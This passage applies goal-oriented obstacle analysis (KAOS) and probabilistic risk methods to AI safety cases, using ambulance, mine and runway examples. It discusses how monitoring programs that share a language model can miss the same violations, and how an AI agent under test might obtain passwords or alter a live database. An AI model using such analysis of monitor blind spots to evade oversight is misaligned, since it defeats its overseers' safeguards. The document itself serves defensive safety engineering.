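The easiest method is to go through a list of common kinds of failure. Van Lamsweerde and Letier give heuristics of the form "if the goal has this feature, consider that type of obstacle". They based these partly on their formal patterns and partly on experience, including Potts's. Most of the examples below concern an AI agent under test.

| If the party … | Consider | Example |
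|---|---|---|
| has to observe something | information that is unavailable, late or wrong | Dispatch records list a busy ambulance as free |
| needs a resource | a resource that is unavailable, late, out of order or the wrong one | The monitoring program runs out of memory |
| depends on a message | a message that gets lost, corrupted or delivered to the wrong place | A halt order goes to a different AI agent |
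| has to respond to a signal | a signal that the party ignores, notices too late or confuses with another | Staff take a real alert for a drill |
| relies on something that must last | its failure halfway through | The log stops in the middle of a test |

Wrong beliefs get the most detailed treatment. A party may hold one because its source supplied false information, someone corrupted the information on the way, or the information went out of date. The party may also have forgotten the information, drawn the wrong conclusion from it, or confused it with something else, such as another object of the same kind, another value or another unit of measurement. A "belief" here can be just a number in memory. In one of van Lamsweerde's examples, a train controller keeps the doors closed whenever the measured speed is not zero. If the sensor reads zero on a moving train, the controller has a wrong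 belief and may open the doors.

Pilots sometimes lose track of what the cockpit software is doing. Van Lamsweerde and Letier note that researchers have linked this *mode confusion* to a significant number of critical incidents. The list also suggests a plausible obstacle to Avoid [OutsideChangeDuringTest], in which the AI agent confuses a live database with the test copy. The agent could then break the goal while trying to follow its instructions.

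Heuristics are quick, but van Lamsweerde and Letier warn that they are much less accurate than the formal techniques and do not guarantee that the resulting obstacles are correct or complete. They also depend on experience with similar systems, and experience with AI agents is still limited. Most of them describe mistakes and breakdowns, so finding obstacles created by someone who wants the goal to fail requires a separate search.

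### Starting from the goal or from the catastrophe

All these techniques start from a goal, and van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend starting from the leaf goals. They consider it much easier to work out what people want than what they don't want, so they advise engineers to refine the wanted goals all the way down before asking how each leaf goal could fail. Specific goals also have more specific obstacles. "The crew confuses two locations" suggests a scenario and some remedies, while "nobody resolves the incident" suggests little of either. Van Lamsweerde adds that engineers can still trace the effects of a failed leaf goal back up the graph.

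AI developers often work in the opposite direction. The framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* begins with catastrophic outcomes and works back through causal pathways to threat scenarios. There is a good case for this order too, because a search at the leaves can only find ways for existing leaf goals to fail. If nobody has written a goal about which passwords an AI agent can obtain, a leaked password obstructs no leaf goal. Someone who asks what would be enough to cause an outside change is more likely to think of the leaked password.

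Starting from the outcome also helps engineers find harmful combinations of obstacles. Van Lamsweerde and Letier report that in both failures of the London ambulance system, several obstacles together had a worse effect than each would have had alone. Engineers who go through the leaf goals one by one might judge every obstacle tolerable and miss an intolerable combination.

Wanted outcomes are also probably not always easier to state than unwanted ones. They are for an ambulance service, but people want a general-purpose AI agent to do whatever they ask next, which is less definite than "changes nothing outside the test environment." A more serious problem with starting from a catastrophe is that the search may never reach anything a particular party can act on. For example, "Attackers use a model to help them release a pathogen" doesn't specify who failed to do what.

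When the root is an Avoid goal, engineers can both identify obstacles to it and refine it from the top. The negation of □ ¬U is ◊ U, the feared outcome itself. Any more specific obstacle must entail ◊ U, so a threat scenario qualifies only if it is sufficient to bring U about. Each obstacle needs to cover only its own case, unlike a refinement of Avoid [AICatastrophe]. Engineers can refine the Avoid goal by blocking necessary milestones, such as acquiring the pathogen.

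In Van Lamsweerde and Letier's model of the mine, the root goal is Avoid [MinerDrowning]. Its subgoals are that the mine doesn't flood and that no miner is in a flooded mine. The goals further down are mostly things that people want: the pump extracts the water, the inflow stays limited, an alarm sounds and the miners leave after it. The engineers identify excessive inflow as an obstacle by looking only at the goal of keeping the inflow limited. Because the root goal is to avoid drowning rather than flooding, they can also see that excessive inflow need not kill anyone if the miners get out in time.

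A team testing an AI agent could refine Avoid [OutsideChangeDuringTest] down to leaf goals and look for obstacles to each. People who haven't seen the leaf goals could write scenarios that would result in an outside change. If the refinement is complete and Dom is true, each scenario must break at least one leaf goal. If a possible scenario breaks none of them, the team has missed a subgoal or believes something false about the domain.

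## Turning obstacles into new requirements

Once engineers know how a goal can fail, they have to decide how to respond. Van Lamsweerde and Letier describe strategies they call *resolutions*. Some eliminate the obstacle, some make it rarer, and others let it happen but limit its effects. In the table, G and O are the conditions inside the goal □ G and the obstacle ◊ O.

| Strategy | What the engineers do | Formal shape |
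|---|---|---|
| Goal substitution | Refine the parent goal in another way | Different subgoals, without G, entail the parent |
| Change of responsible party | Assign G to someone or something else | G stays the same |
| Prevention | Add a goal | □ ¬O |
| Weakening | Replace G with a less ambitious G′ | G ⊨ G′, and O no longer defeats G′ |
| Changing the domain | Change the facts in Dom | O becomes impossible, or no longer defeats G |
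| Reduction | Make the obstacle rarer | The probability of O falls |
| Restoration | Add a goal | O ⇒ ◊ G |
| Weak mitigation | Add a goal | O ⇒ G′, where G′ is a weaker version of G |
| Strong mitigation | Add a goal | O ⇒ G′, where G′ is a goal above G |
| Doing nothing | Accept the obstacle | None |

### Eliminating an obstacle

Ambulance crews sometimes get lost in an unfamiliar part of the city. Van Lamsweerde suggests a *goal substitution*: the service sends ambulances only to incidents in their own division. This replaces the goal of allocating any ambulance that is near enough, which removes the obstacle. The drawback is that an ambulance just across the boundary can't be sent. Similarly, if a team testing an AI agent can't keep a list of forbidden websites complete, it could drop the list and give the agent a recorded copy of the web.

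A *change of responsible party* keeps the goal but gives it to someone or something more reliable. If participants don't answer the meeting scheduler, their secretaries can answer for them. This strategy can also turn an assumption into a requirement, as when a program replaces the staff member who responds to alerts about an AI agent.

*Prevention* adds the goal that the obstacle never occurs. If trains may exceed their speed limit, the new goal is that they never do, and it can be assigned to an automatic brake. If a domain expert says that the obstacle cannot occur anyway, van Lamsweerde and Letier add □ ¬O (the obstacle O never occurs) to the domain properties, Dom, and leave the goals unchanged.

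Some obstacles need time to develop, which gives engineers another way to prevent them. Suppose that O can occur only if some condition P has already lasted for a time d. Writing ■≤d P for "P has held throughout the last d", the fact and the new goal are:

O ⇒ ■≤d P

P ⇒ ◊≤d ¬P

If P always ends within d, it never lasts long enough for O to occur. In Van Lamsweerde and Letier's example, O is an intruder corrupting data and P is "nobody has detected the intrusion". The strategy depends on knowing d. If an AI agent can do in five minutes what takes a human intruder a day, a goal to detect every intrusion within a day will not prevent the corruption.

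*Weakening* suits goals that were too ambitious from the start. People can't be expected to attend a meeting they heard about an hour before, so the goal should apply only to those who knew in time:

Intended ∧ InformedInTime ∧ Convenient ⇒ ◊ Participates

InformedInTime means that the person learned of the meeting at least N days before it. The change makes this goal easier but a neighbouring one harder, since someone now has to inform every participant N days ahead. Engineers must carry such changes through the whole goal graph, or the refinement may become incomplete. They should also be reluctant to weaken an Avoid goal at the top of the graph, because that means accepting some cases of the unacceptable outcome.

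*Changing the domain* is the least obvious strategy. London ambulance crews could take a different ambulance from the one the software had allocated, because the order they received at the station gave the incident's location. Van Lamsweerde and Letier propose showing the location only on a terminal inside the allocated ambulance, so a crew in the wrong vehicle wouldn't know where to go. Engineers can also let the obstacle occur but make it harmless. With videoconferencing, an inconvenient location no longer keeps anyone from a meeting. If a team replaces every real password on its test machines with a fake one, an AI agent that finds a password still can't use it to change anything outside the test.

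### Reducing or tolerating it

Van Lamsweerde and Letier's examples of *reduction* all work by motivating people. Libraries fine borrowers who return books late, and some transport companies reward crews who arrive on time. Training a language model to refuse harmful requests is probably also reduction, since the model complies with them less often but still can.

*Restoration* lets the goal fail for a while and then requires it to hold again. For example, if a journal's reviewer loses a paper, the editors send another copy. This is fine when a temporary failure does little harm, but it can't help with an irreversible outcome.

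*Weak mitigation* secures a lesser version of the goal. A participant who can't come at the last minute should at least tell the organisers, so the new target is that everyone either takes part or sends an excuse. *Strong mitigation* is better, because the goal fails but a more important goal above it still holds. In the mine, Avoid [MinerDrowning] is above the goal of keeping the mine from flooding. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, in *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models*, add a goal for the case where the pump breaks down:

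PumpSwitchOn ∧ PumpFailure ⇒ ◊≤10 min MinerOut

The mine may flood, but nobody drowns. This works only if the water takes more than ten minutes to become dangerous. The engineers have to check this claim about the mine and add it to Dom.

Another example of strong mitigation is software that stops the consequences when a language model complies with a harmful request. But strong mitigation always needs a higher-level goal, and the top goal has none above it. So once the unacceptable outcome has occurred, only weaker goals are left.

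The last option is to do nothing, which van Lamsweerde and Letier reserve for obstacles without significant consequences. Engineers can also put off the decision until the system is running. *Software Requirements Engineering* (Cailliau, 2018), a doctoral thesis that van Lamsweerde supervised, gives the example of a flood warning system that measures a river's speed with either an ultrasound sensor or a camera. The software counts how often each obstacle occurs and switches to a better countermeasure when an important goal is met less often than its target. This approach requires failures that are frequent enough to count and mild enough to survive. Cailliau adds that changing a very critical system during operation may make it hard to certify.

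### New goals have obstacles too

Most resolutions add or change a goal, and the new goal can fail like any other. Evacuating the miners depends on an alarm sounding and on the miners leaving when they hear it. The alarm may be broken, or the miners may have heard so many false alarms that they stay. Engineers therefore refine each new goal into leaf goals and look for obstacles again.

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde begin with a simple test. The obstacle that a countermeasure CG is meant to resolve must not defeat the countermeasure as well:

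{◊ O, Dom} ⊭ ¬CG

An emergency pump passes this test for the obstacle "the main pump breaks down". But a power cut, another obstacle on the list, would stop both pumps if they shared a power line. The test covers only the original obstacle, so it can't replace a full search for obstacles.

A countermeasure is *valid* if it passes the test and, together with the neighbouring goals, guarantees some goal above the one that failed. The published proof is meant to show that every valid countermeasure makes this higher goal more likely to hold, but it only shows that the probability doesn't fall. For it to rise, the obstacle must have some chance of occurring and the countermeasure some chance of working when it does. The higher goal in the proof's comparison may also have been weakened to accommodate the countermeasure. A weaker goal is easier to meet, so a team could report steady progress while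 mostly lowering its targets.

Adding countermeasures also clutters the model. With two obstacles, a goal G turns into "G if neither occurs, CG1 if the first does, CG2 if the second does", and every subgoal inherits these cases. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde leave G unchanged and attach the note "except O then CG", where O is an obstacle and CG is its countermeasure goal. Readers can still see what the system normally does, and engineers can add one exception at a time.

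The search for obstacles could in principle go on forever, but Van Lamsweerde and Letier stop when the remaining obstacles are acceptable without resolution. They also advise against choosing resolutions too early, because an obstacle that looks minor may obstruct an important goal that nobody has written down yet.

Cailliau decides whether another round of looking for obstacles is worth the effort by calculating how much difference the countermeasure could make. His main example is a pool of spent nuclear fuel that needs extra water if its cooling fails. He considers adding a second pump and finds that the probability of supplying the water is 81.7% if that pump always fails and 94.9% if it always works. A difference of a tenth of a percentage point wouldn't justify more analysis, but the difference here is 13 points, so it makes sense to look for obstacles to the second pump.

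### Choosing with probabilities

Engineers rarely have the resources to resolve every obstacle. In later work at Louvain, van Lamsweerde and Cailliau give each obstacle a probability and each important goal a *required degree of satisfaction*, the lowest acceptable probability that the goal holds. The ORCON standard sets this degree at 95% for the ambulance service's 14-minute goal. A goal that allows no exceptions has a required degree of 100%.

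Here is a small example with invented numbers. A person should read each alert about an AI agent within ten minutes in at least 95% of cases. Any one of three independent obstacles defeats the goal:

| Obstacle | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nobody is on duty | 0.02 |
| Staff take the alert for a drill | 0.05 |
| The message gets lost | 0.01 |

The goal holds if none of them occurs, so its probability is

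0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.922

which is too low. Suppose that the team starts announcing its drills in advance, and that this cuts the second probability to 0.005. The result is then

0.98 × 0.995 × 0.99 ≈ 0.965

and the goal meets its target. The calculation also shows which efforts would be wasted. If the team makes sure that someone is always on duty but leaves the drills as they are, it reaches only 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.941. And it doesn't have to get the second obstacle down to 0.005, because anything up to about 0.0208 is enough. A cheaper countermeasure might do.

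Real models need more steps, because obstacles have causes and goals have subgoals. Van Lamsweerde works through the ambulance case from the bottom up. A crew is in an unfamiliar area with probability 0.2, its satellite navigation fails with probability 0.1, and if both happen it gets lost with probability 0.95. Multiplying these gives a 0.019 probability of getting lost this way. Together with traffic jams and breakdowns, this makes a mobilised ambulance late in about 4.3% of cases. Adding failures in allocating and mobilising ambulances lowers the probability of meeting the top goal to 0.928, short of the required 0.95. No single obstacle causes the shortfall alone, so engineers who tested each one separately against the 95% target would have missed it.

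Engineers consider cost when they compare sets of countermeasures. For the fuel pool, Cailliau considers six possible countermeasures, which make 64 combinations. Of these, 24 bring the water supply up to its required 95%, and none brings it above 97.2%. Assuming all six countermeasures cost the same, he finds that two are enough and that the best pair is repairing the cooling system and adding a backup power supply.

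He tries every combination of countermeasures, which soon becomes impractical because each extra countermeasure doubles the number to try. A more serious limitation, which he acknowledges, is that the calculation ignores how countermeasures affect each other and the obstacles. For example, staff may read alerts less carefully if they know that a program will suspend the AI agent at every alert.

### When failures share a cause

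The multiplication in the alert example assumes that the three obstacles are independent. If they aren't, the chance that at least one occurs is still between 0.05, the largest of the three probabilities, and 0.08, their sum. The goal's probability is therefore between 0.92 and 0.95. The team would reach its target only if the obstacles happened to overlap almost completely, so it should act whether or not they are independent. After the improvement, the range is 0.965 to 0.98, comfortably above the target.

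Cailliau describes a case where ignoring a shared cause makes a system look worse than it is. A pump and a valve must both work, and a power cut, with a probability of 0.04, stops both. Multiplying 0.96 by 0.96 gives about 0.92, but this counts the power cut twice, and the correct probability that both work is 0.96. He avoids the mistake by first listing the combinations of basic obstacles that defeat the top goal, then putting in the probabilities.

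With backup safeguards, the error goes the other way and can be much larger. Suppose two monitoring programs each miss 5% of an AI agent's violations, and harm follows only if both miss the same violation. If the misses are independent, both programs fail in 0.25% of cases, or 1 in 400. If the programs rely on the same language model and have the same blind spots, they may both fail in 5% of cases, or 1 in 20. Protection against catastrophes usually consists of several such layers. Each added layer lowers the calculated probability of failure, but also makes that figure depend more on the unchecked assumption that the layers fail independently.

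Cailliau's method handles a shared cause correctly only if someone has thought to include it in the model. He also leaves open how to handle obstacles that make each other more likely over time, for example when one failure overloads the staff who would have caught the next.

### Rare events and uncertain estimates

Engineers can look up failure rates for pumps and sensors in databases that industries have built over decades, but no such record exists for a catastrophe that has never happened. Counting failures in tests can help with the more ordinary obstacles further down the graph, but it is of little use for an event that should occur less than once in a million tests.

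Cailliau defines a goal's probability by the worst state the system can be in. If an alarm works with probability 0.3, 0.2 or 0.1 depending on the state, he uses 0.1. For a goal that must hold at every moment, this often gives 0, because one bad state is enough. He therefore relaxes such goals to cover a limited period, such as "the water stays high enough for the next 30 minutes". An Avoid goal about a catastrophe also needs a period, because the chance of avoiding the catastrophe depends on how long the period is. At a constant risk of 1% a year, that chance is 99% over one year but about 37% over a century.

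Without data on how often failures occur, engineers have to ask experts, who disagree. Cailliau shows that how engineers average the experts' answers matters even when the experts agree on the overall probability. In one example, two experts put the chance of a power failure at 0.3, but one thinks cables cause most failures and the other blames batteries. If the engineers take the geometric mean for each cause and then add the two, they get 0.28 instead of 0.3. The ordinary average gives the right sum here, but it gives the wrong result when two things must fail together. None of the averages he compares gets both cases right.

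The choice of average matters far more for rare events. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in a million, the ordinary average is about 1 in 200 and the geometric mean is 1 in 10,000. A safeguard that looks essential at 1 in 200 may look like a waste of money at 1 in 10,000.

One remedy is for engineers to ask each expert about quantities that are already known, such as how often a temperature sensor breaks, and give more weight to experts whose answers are both accurate and precise. Cailliau describes two ways of doing this and doesn't say which is better. For AI, it would be easy to ask experts to predict the results of tests that a developer has already run. But someone who predicts test results well may not be able to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, and there is no record of past catastrophes to check their estimates against.

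Another remedy is to keep the uncertainty in the calculation. Each expert gives a low, a middle and a high estimate of an obstacle's probability, such as 10%, 15% and 30% for a pump failure. A program then picks values at random from these ranges, calculates the probability that the top goal is met, and repeats this many times. In one of Cailliau's examples, the goal of supplying water to the pool must be met with a probability of at least 80%. The results range from 71.3% to 84.1% and average 78.6%, just below the target. They also give a 73% chance that the system misses the target, which the average alone doesn't show. Cailliau also measures how far below the target the misses tend to be. Engineers can then choose countermeasures that bring the chance of a miss below a limit, such as 5%.

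Ranges show uncertainty better than a single number does, but they still come from experts. Suppose that an AI developer splits a biological attack into five steps and asks experts how likely an attacker with access to the model is to succeed at each. If every estimate is three times too low, the product is 243 times too low. In random sampling, errors in different steps partly cancel out unless someone programs the simulation to correlate them. The experts' actual errors may not cancel out, because an expert who underestimates how much a model helps an attacker at one step will probably do so at the others. Cailliau also notes that this kind of simulation needs many more runs when the events are rare.

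Relative figures are safer to rely on than absolute ones. A safeguard that stops nine out of ten attempts cuts the risk to a tenth whether there is one attempt a year or a hundred, as long as the attempts stay the same. But attackers look for whatever still works, so a safeguard that blocks one route 99% of the time achieves little if another route is open half the time. Cailliau leaves open how his method would apply to malicious parties. Assuming the worst state, as he does, seems the right place to start, because an attacker would try to bring it about.

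None of these techniques assigns a probability to an obstacle that is missing from the model. The calculation treats it as impossible.

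## When a list of obstacles is complete

Engineers can only resolve the obstacles they have found, so they need some way of telling whether any are missing. Van Lamsweerde and Letier call a set of obstacles O1, …, On to a goal G *domain-complete* if

{¬O1, …, ¬On, Dom} ⊨ G

A list of obstacles is complete if the goal holds whenever the domain properties are true and none of the obstacles occurs. So if the goal fails while the domain properties are true, at least one obstacle on the list has occurred. The search for obstacles should be exhaustive for safety and security goals. For other goals, when to stop depends on costs and benefits.

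Engineers need a list of obstacles that is complete and whose entries are specific enough to resolve. A list with the single entry "the goal fails" is always complete, since ruling out that entry amounts to assuming the goal, but it is useless because nobody could act on it.

### The runway example

The landing at Warsaw is a good example of how much completeness demands. Suppose that reverse thrust, which slows a plane by directing the engines' thrust forward, should be available whenever the plane is moving on the runway. Van Lamsweerde and Letier split this goal into an assumption about the wheels and a requirement on the software:

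MovingOnRunway ⇒ WheelsTurning

WheelsTurning ⇒ ReverseThrustEnabled

The three obstacles that regression gave for this assumption each come from one domain property:

| | Domain property | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | WheelsTurning ⇒ WheelsOut | ◊ (MovingOnRunway ∧ ¬WheelsOut) |
| D2 | WheelsTurning ⇒ ¬WheelsBlocked | ◊ (MovingOnRunway ∧ WheelsBlocked) |
| D3 | WheelsTurning ⇒ ¬Aquaplaning | ◊ (MovingOnRunway ∧ Aquaplaning) |

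Now suppose that none of these obstacles ever occurs. Any plane moving on the runway then has its wheels out and unblocked, and it isn't aquaplaning. Are its wheels turning? D1 to D3 can't settle this. They state what the wheels need in order to turn, and a plane could have all of it while its wheels stand still. The list is complete only if Dom contains a fourth property:

MovingOnRunway ∧ WheelsOut ∧ ¬WheelsBlocked ∧ ¬Aquaplaning ⇒ WheelsTurning (D4)

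Regression needs only necessary conditions, which experts can supply one at a time, but D4 is a sufficient condition. It implies the much stronger claim that nothing else could keep the wheels from turning. That claim is not quite true, because the wheels don't turn while the plane is in the air and they take a moment to spin up after touchdown.

### Completing the list

The same paper gives a procedure for filling the gaps. The goal has the form □ GC and each obstacle has the form ◊ OCi, where GC and OCi are conditions that are true or false at a given moment.

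1. Form the residual obstacle O* = ◊ (¬GC ∧ ¬OC1 ∧ … ∧ ¬OCk). It occurs if the goal's condition fails at a moment when none of the known obstacles is present.
2. Check whether O* is consistent with Dom. If it isn't, the list is already complete.
3. If O* is possible but too vague to act on, break it down by regression or with a proved pattern.
4. Repeat the steps with the results.

Adding O* makes any list complete at once, because O* stands for "anything else". In the runway example it reads:

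◊ (MovingOnRunway ∧ ¬WheelsTurning ∧ WheelsOut ∧ ¬WheelsBlocked ∧ ¬Aquaplaning)

If D4 is in Dom, this cannot happen and the search is over. Otherwise the engineers ask what else could keep the wheels still. One possibility is that the plane has only just touched down, so they add this as a fourth obstacle and form a new O*.

When engineers break an obstacle into smaller ones, these must cover every way the original obstacle can occur. Some of the proved patterns guarantee this, including the one that separates scheduler requests that never arrive from those that arrive but go unanswered. But the engineers again need facts about the domain to list everything that could stop a request from arriving.

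Sometimes nobody can rule O* out or break it down any further. It can then stay on the list, and engineers can resolve it like any other obstacle, provided that the countermeasure works whatever the cause. A switch that lets pilots enable reverse thrust by hand would help no matter why the wheels aren't turning. (It would also need a safeguard against use in the air.)

### From a complete list to a ruled-out outcome

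Suppose that a team has a complete list and has resolved everything on it. The argument that it has ruled out every unacceptable outcome then has five premises:

1. The list of unacceptable outcomes leaves out nothing that must not happen.
2. Words such as "harm" in that list have a meaning that people can check.
3. Every statement in Dom is true.
4. For each outcome U on the list, the obstacles to Avoid [U] are domain-complete.
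5. The resolutions work, so none of these obstacles ever occurs.

The last three premises imply that □ ¬U holds for every U on the list. The other two connect these formulas with what people fear. The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a premise. The premise that the resolutions work can be checked largely by testing, though testing is especially difficult for trained models. The other premises face objections that testing cannot resolve.

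### Outcomes that nobody foresaw

When people list possible outcomes, they mostly imagine what has happened before. Programs that compile such lists have the same weakness. *LITMUS* (2026) describes one that searches the scientific literature for the risks of a particular use of a language model. Its verdicts matched those of a majority of experts in 49 of 50 sampled cases, but it works less well when little has been written about a risk. Another program has a language model write accident scenarios based on voluntary reports from aviation staff. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) warns that these reports are biased towards hazards that someone noticed and survived. They under-represent catastrophes, so a list drawn from incident reports may have its biggest gaps among the most serious outcomes.

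The best reply is to list only ends, not means. When engineers in the 1930s adopted CFCs as a safe refrigerator coolant, nobody would have listed "damage to the ozone layer" as an outcome to avoid, but they could easily have listed "many additional deaths from cancer", which covers it. There are far fewer outcomes that people regard as catastrophes than ways to cause them, so a complete list of ends seems achievable.

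Listing ends mostly shifts the difficulty elsewhere. The refrigerator engineers would have had the right Avoid goal but still missed the obstacle, because nobody's Dom included the chemistry. Listing ends also doesn't help with effects that people don't yet regard as harmful.

### Harm without a clear threshold

A proof about Avoid [Harm] can be valid even if "Harm" has no definite meaning. A team can usually fix this by replacing the vague word with something observable, as with "loss of control". Gradual harm is more difficult. Suppose that each conversation with a chatbot makes a user slightly less inclined to see friends. There is no moment at which Harm becomes true, and each conversation on its own satisfies the Avoid goal, but a thousand conversations together may still do harm. The same problem arises when harm is spread over many people or many AI agents.

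When no single contribution causes the harm, engineers can write the goal about the total. Regulators do this for air pollution. No single car makes a city's air unhealthy, so they set a limit on the concentration of pollutants in the air and derive limits for each car from it. The exact limit is somewhat arbitrary, but it is enough for an Avoid goal because whether the air exceeds it at a given moment is a matter of fact.

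This works because instruments can measure the pollutants. Deaths and financial losses can also be counted, although a developer that sees only its own users can't add up the effects of everyone's models. Loneliness and trust in elections are much harder to measure, and the objection still applies to them. A team that leaves such harms out because it can't define them should say so in the list, or readers will assume the list is complete.

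### A changing environment

Physical laws are safe to put in Dom because they don't change, but many of the facts an AI safety argument relies on do change. "Finding a flaw in this software takes an expert several weeks" may be true when a team writes it down and false once anyone can give the job to an AI agent. The proof is still valid, but its conclusion may be false even though the system hasn't changed.

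*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a similar problem. Analysts use STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) to look for hazards in the control actions and feedback that link the parts of a system. They consider how safety can fail even when every process works as designed, for instance because someone misunderstands the process.

A team can reduce this problem by keeping Dom small and treating anything that might change as an assumption, with a person assigned to check it and a date for the next check. The goal graph shows which goals depend on each assumption, so the team knows which parts of the argument to redo if an assumption turns out to be false. The team still has to find out in time, and a yearly review is too infrequent if attackers can gain a new ability in March and use it in April.

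*4D-ARE* (2026) raises a related objection, that goal-oriented methods assume consistent agents, whereas agents built on language models are probabilistic. This is a good reason to keep "the model refuses such requests" out of Dom, but obstacle analysis still applies, because an obstacle only has to be possible. A model that complies with one harmful request in a thousand still provides one. The paper also objects that KAOS treats obstacles as exceptions, while AI agents need "must not do" rules as their primary constraints, but Avoid goals in KAOS are such rules.

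### Complete relative to what people know

One weakness of the domain-completeness premise is that a team can make any list complete by adding a strong enough statement to Dom. Once someone writes down D4, the search for obstacles to the wheels turning ends, even if D4 is false. A team with a deadline will be tempted to do this, and "we have proved that the list is complete" sounds more reassuring than it should. Van Lamsweerde and Letier stress that completeness is relative to what is known about the domain.

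But this relativity is also useful. Every safety argument relies on some belief that nothing else can go wrong. An informal review can leave that belief unstated, but the proof fails until someone writes it down, which makes clear exactly what the argument rests on. Suppose the engineers had thought only of missing wheels and blocked wheels. To complete their list, they would have had to write that the wheels turn on any plane that is moving on the runway with its wheels out and unblocked. A pilot who had landed on a wet runway could have told them this was wrong.

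The reply depends on how well people can judge the belief. Mechanics understand wheels well. For a trained model, the counterpart of D4 would be a statement like "the model refuses every harmful request unless the user does one of the following things", and nobody has a theory of language models that could support it. So O* remains possible no matter how many ways around the model's training the team has catalogued. The team should keep O* on the list and resolve it outside the model.

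### Generating obstacles by program

In 2012, Alrajeh and colleagues published a program designed to achieve domain-completeness. It repeats its cycle of model checking and learning until the model checker finds no further way for the goal to fail. They prove that the process converges to a domain-complete set for any goal consistent with Dom.

Their train example nevertheless has the same gap as the runway example. The program stops after finding two obstacles, an unresponsive driver and a hidden signal, and the paper calls this pair domain-complete. But the two domain properties in the example give only necessary conditions for the train to stop. If the brakes fail, the train can run past a visible signal even though the driver responds, and both properties still hold. The pair is complete only if Dom also includes the property that the train always stops when the driver responds and the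 signal is visible.

The main test was the London Ambulance Service, for which van Lamsweerde and Letier had already derived obstacles by hand. The program generated all of these and some new ones. For the goal that a mobilised ambulance arrives within 11 minutes, the model checker produced a history where the ambulance goes out of service on the way. The learning program compared this with a successful trip and proposed several obstacles, including that the ambulance stops its service and that someone cancels its allocation. Some of the new obstacles matched failures described in the official inquiry, where ambulances didn't reach incidents because they were allocated incorrectly.

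This is encouraging, but it is a weak test of completeness, because the program worked from the same published model of the service as the manual analysis. The search also exposed a mistake in the model itself, which is perhaps more valuable. In one history, an incident counted as resolved before any ambulance had arrived, which meant that a domain property was too weak. Searching for failures in simulation can reveal false beliefs in the same way, as it did for Bennaceur and colleagues.

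The program sometimes proposes obstacles that are too general, such as a driver who is unresponsive when the signal isn't set to stop. Giving it more examples of success reduced this problem.

Engineers then have to change the goals. *Risk-Driven Revision of Requirements Models* (Alrajeh, van Lamsweerde and colleagues, 2016) automates this step for known obstacles. Its program takes some histories in which the obstacle defeats the goal and some in which the obstacle doesn't occur, and searches for the smallest set of changes that makes all the goals hold in all of them. In the handbrake example, where the air conditioning can speed up the engine, the program replaces the accelerator with a manual brake button, which takes twelve changes across six goals. A second round replaces the engine speed with an electronic brake controller.

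In the ambulance model, the service can reassign an incident after issuing an order. The program handled this case by changing the goal "the ambulance that was ordered sets off" to "some ambulance sets off" and adjusting seven other goals to match.

The guarantees cover only the histories that the program receives. One of the program's revisions requires a mobilised ambulance to arrive in time if it is not broken down. This fits the example supplied, in which the ambulance breaks down just as it is mobilised. The revised requirement would still fail if an ambulance set off in working order and broke down halfway.

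### Hazard lists from language models

Neither program can add a fact that is missing from Dom. Language models might, since their training text covers nearly every domain. Researchers have tried this mostly with methods other than KAOS, and their results depend heavily on what they measure.

Some studies measure how much of a model's output is correct, but this doesn't show whether a list of hazards is complete, because a list can be entirely correct and still omit an important hazard. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy on STPA tasks taken from real projects. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) reports much less favourable results for hazard and operability studies (HAZOPs), in which engineers examine how each process in an industrial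 plant could deviate from its design. Only 19% to 37% of the scenarios that the models wrote were semantically valid.

Researchers usually measure a list's coverage by comparing it with the work of experts. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 3,000 hazard analyses that car engineers had made for one malfunction, unintended acceleration. Nine language models were given the driving situation and described the hazard. The models usually scored above 0.9 out of 1 for identifying the people at risk, but no better than 0.2 for matching the engineers' account of how the accident unfolds.

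The models often left out details such as a bend or a slippery road, but the low score may slightly understate how well they did. In one published error, the model leaves out the road's downhill slope, which is also missing from the description of the situation printed with it.

The same models also had to rate each risk. Listing a hazard adds no protection if someone then wrongly dismisses it. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the models placed 41.0% of genuine risks in the lowest class, which requires no special safety measures, up from 14.9%.

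Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, gave a language model a structured procedure and relevant documents. On a small manufacturing example, its hazard lists were better than an ordinary language model's but less complete than those of experts working alone.

Experts' lists have gaps too. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, studied software that plans radiotherapy. Experts had already analysed it twice, and the second analysis alone listed 290 possible failures. Staff who knew the software then questioned four language models about it and obtained 190 candidate failures. After they removed duplicates and irrelevant entries, 79 remained that were not in the earlier analyses.

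The experts rated three of these above the threshold for high risk. All three involved unclear responsibility, for example a user who skips a check because they assume the software or a colleague has done it. That example resembles an entry in an earlier analysis, "necessary physics QA not performed", so some of the 79 may be new causes of known failures rather than new failures. The language models were also poor at setting priorities, with an average risk score of 110 compared with the experts' 36.

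If experts also miss things, agreement with them is a poor measure of completeness. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using two applications deliberately built with security flaws. The flaws are known in advance, so anyone can count how many a list of threats covers. A tool based on GPT-5 covered 65 of 70, while Microsoft's conventional threat modelling tool covered 39. The count doesn't penalise irrelevant threats or measure coverage of flaws that nobody knew how to plant.

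The results for one of the applications, a mock bank with 63 known flaws, also show how misleading agreement between lists can be. One run of the GPT-5 tool covered 54 flaws, another covered 52, and the two together covered 58, so they had 48 in common. Biologists who want to know how many fish are in a lake catch some, mark them, and see how many of a second catch are marked. The same calculation here gives

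54 × 52 / 48 = 58.5

as the estimated total. A team that didn't know the true number would conclude that it had found practically everything, when five flaws were still missing. The method assumes that the two catches are independent. Two runs of the same model probably overlook the same things, so they agree more than independent analysts would.

Newer models have overtaken most of those in these studies and would probably do better. But the arithmetic would be just as misleading for a better model if its runs all tended to miss the same things.

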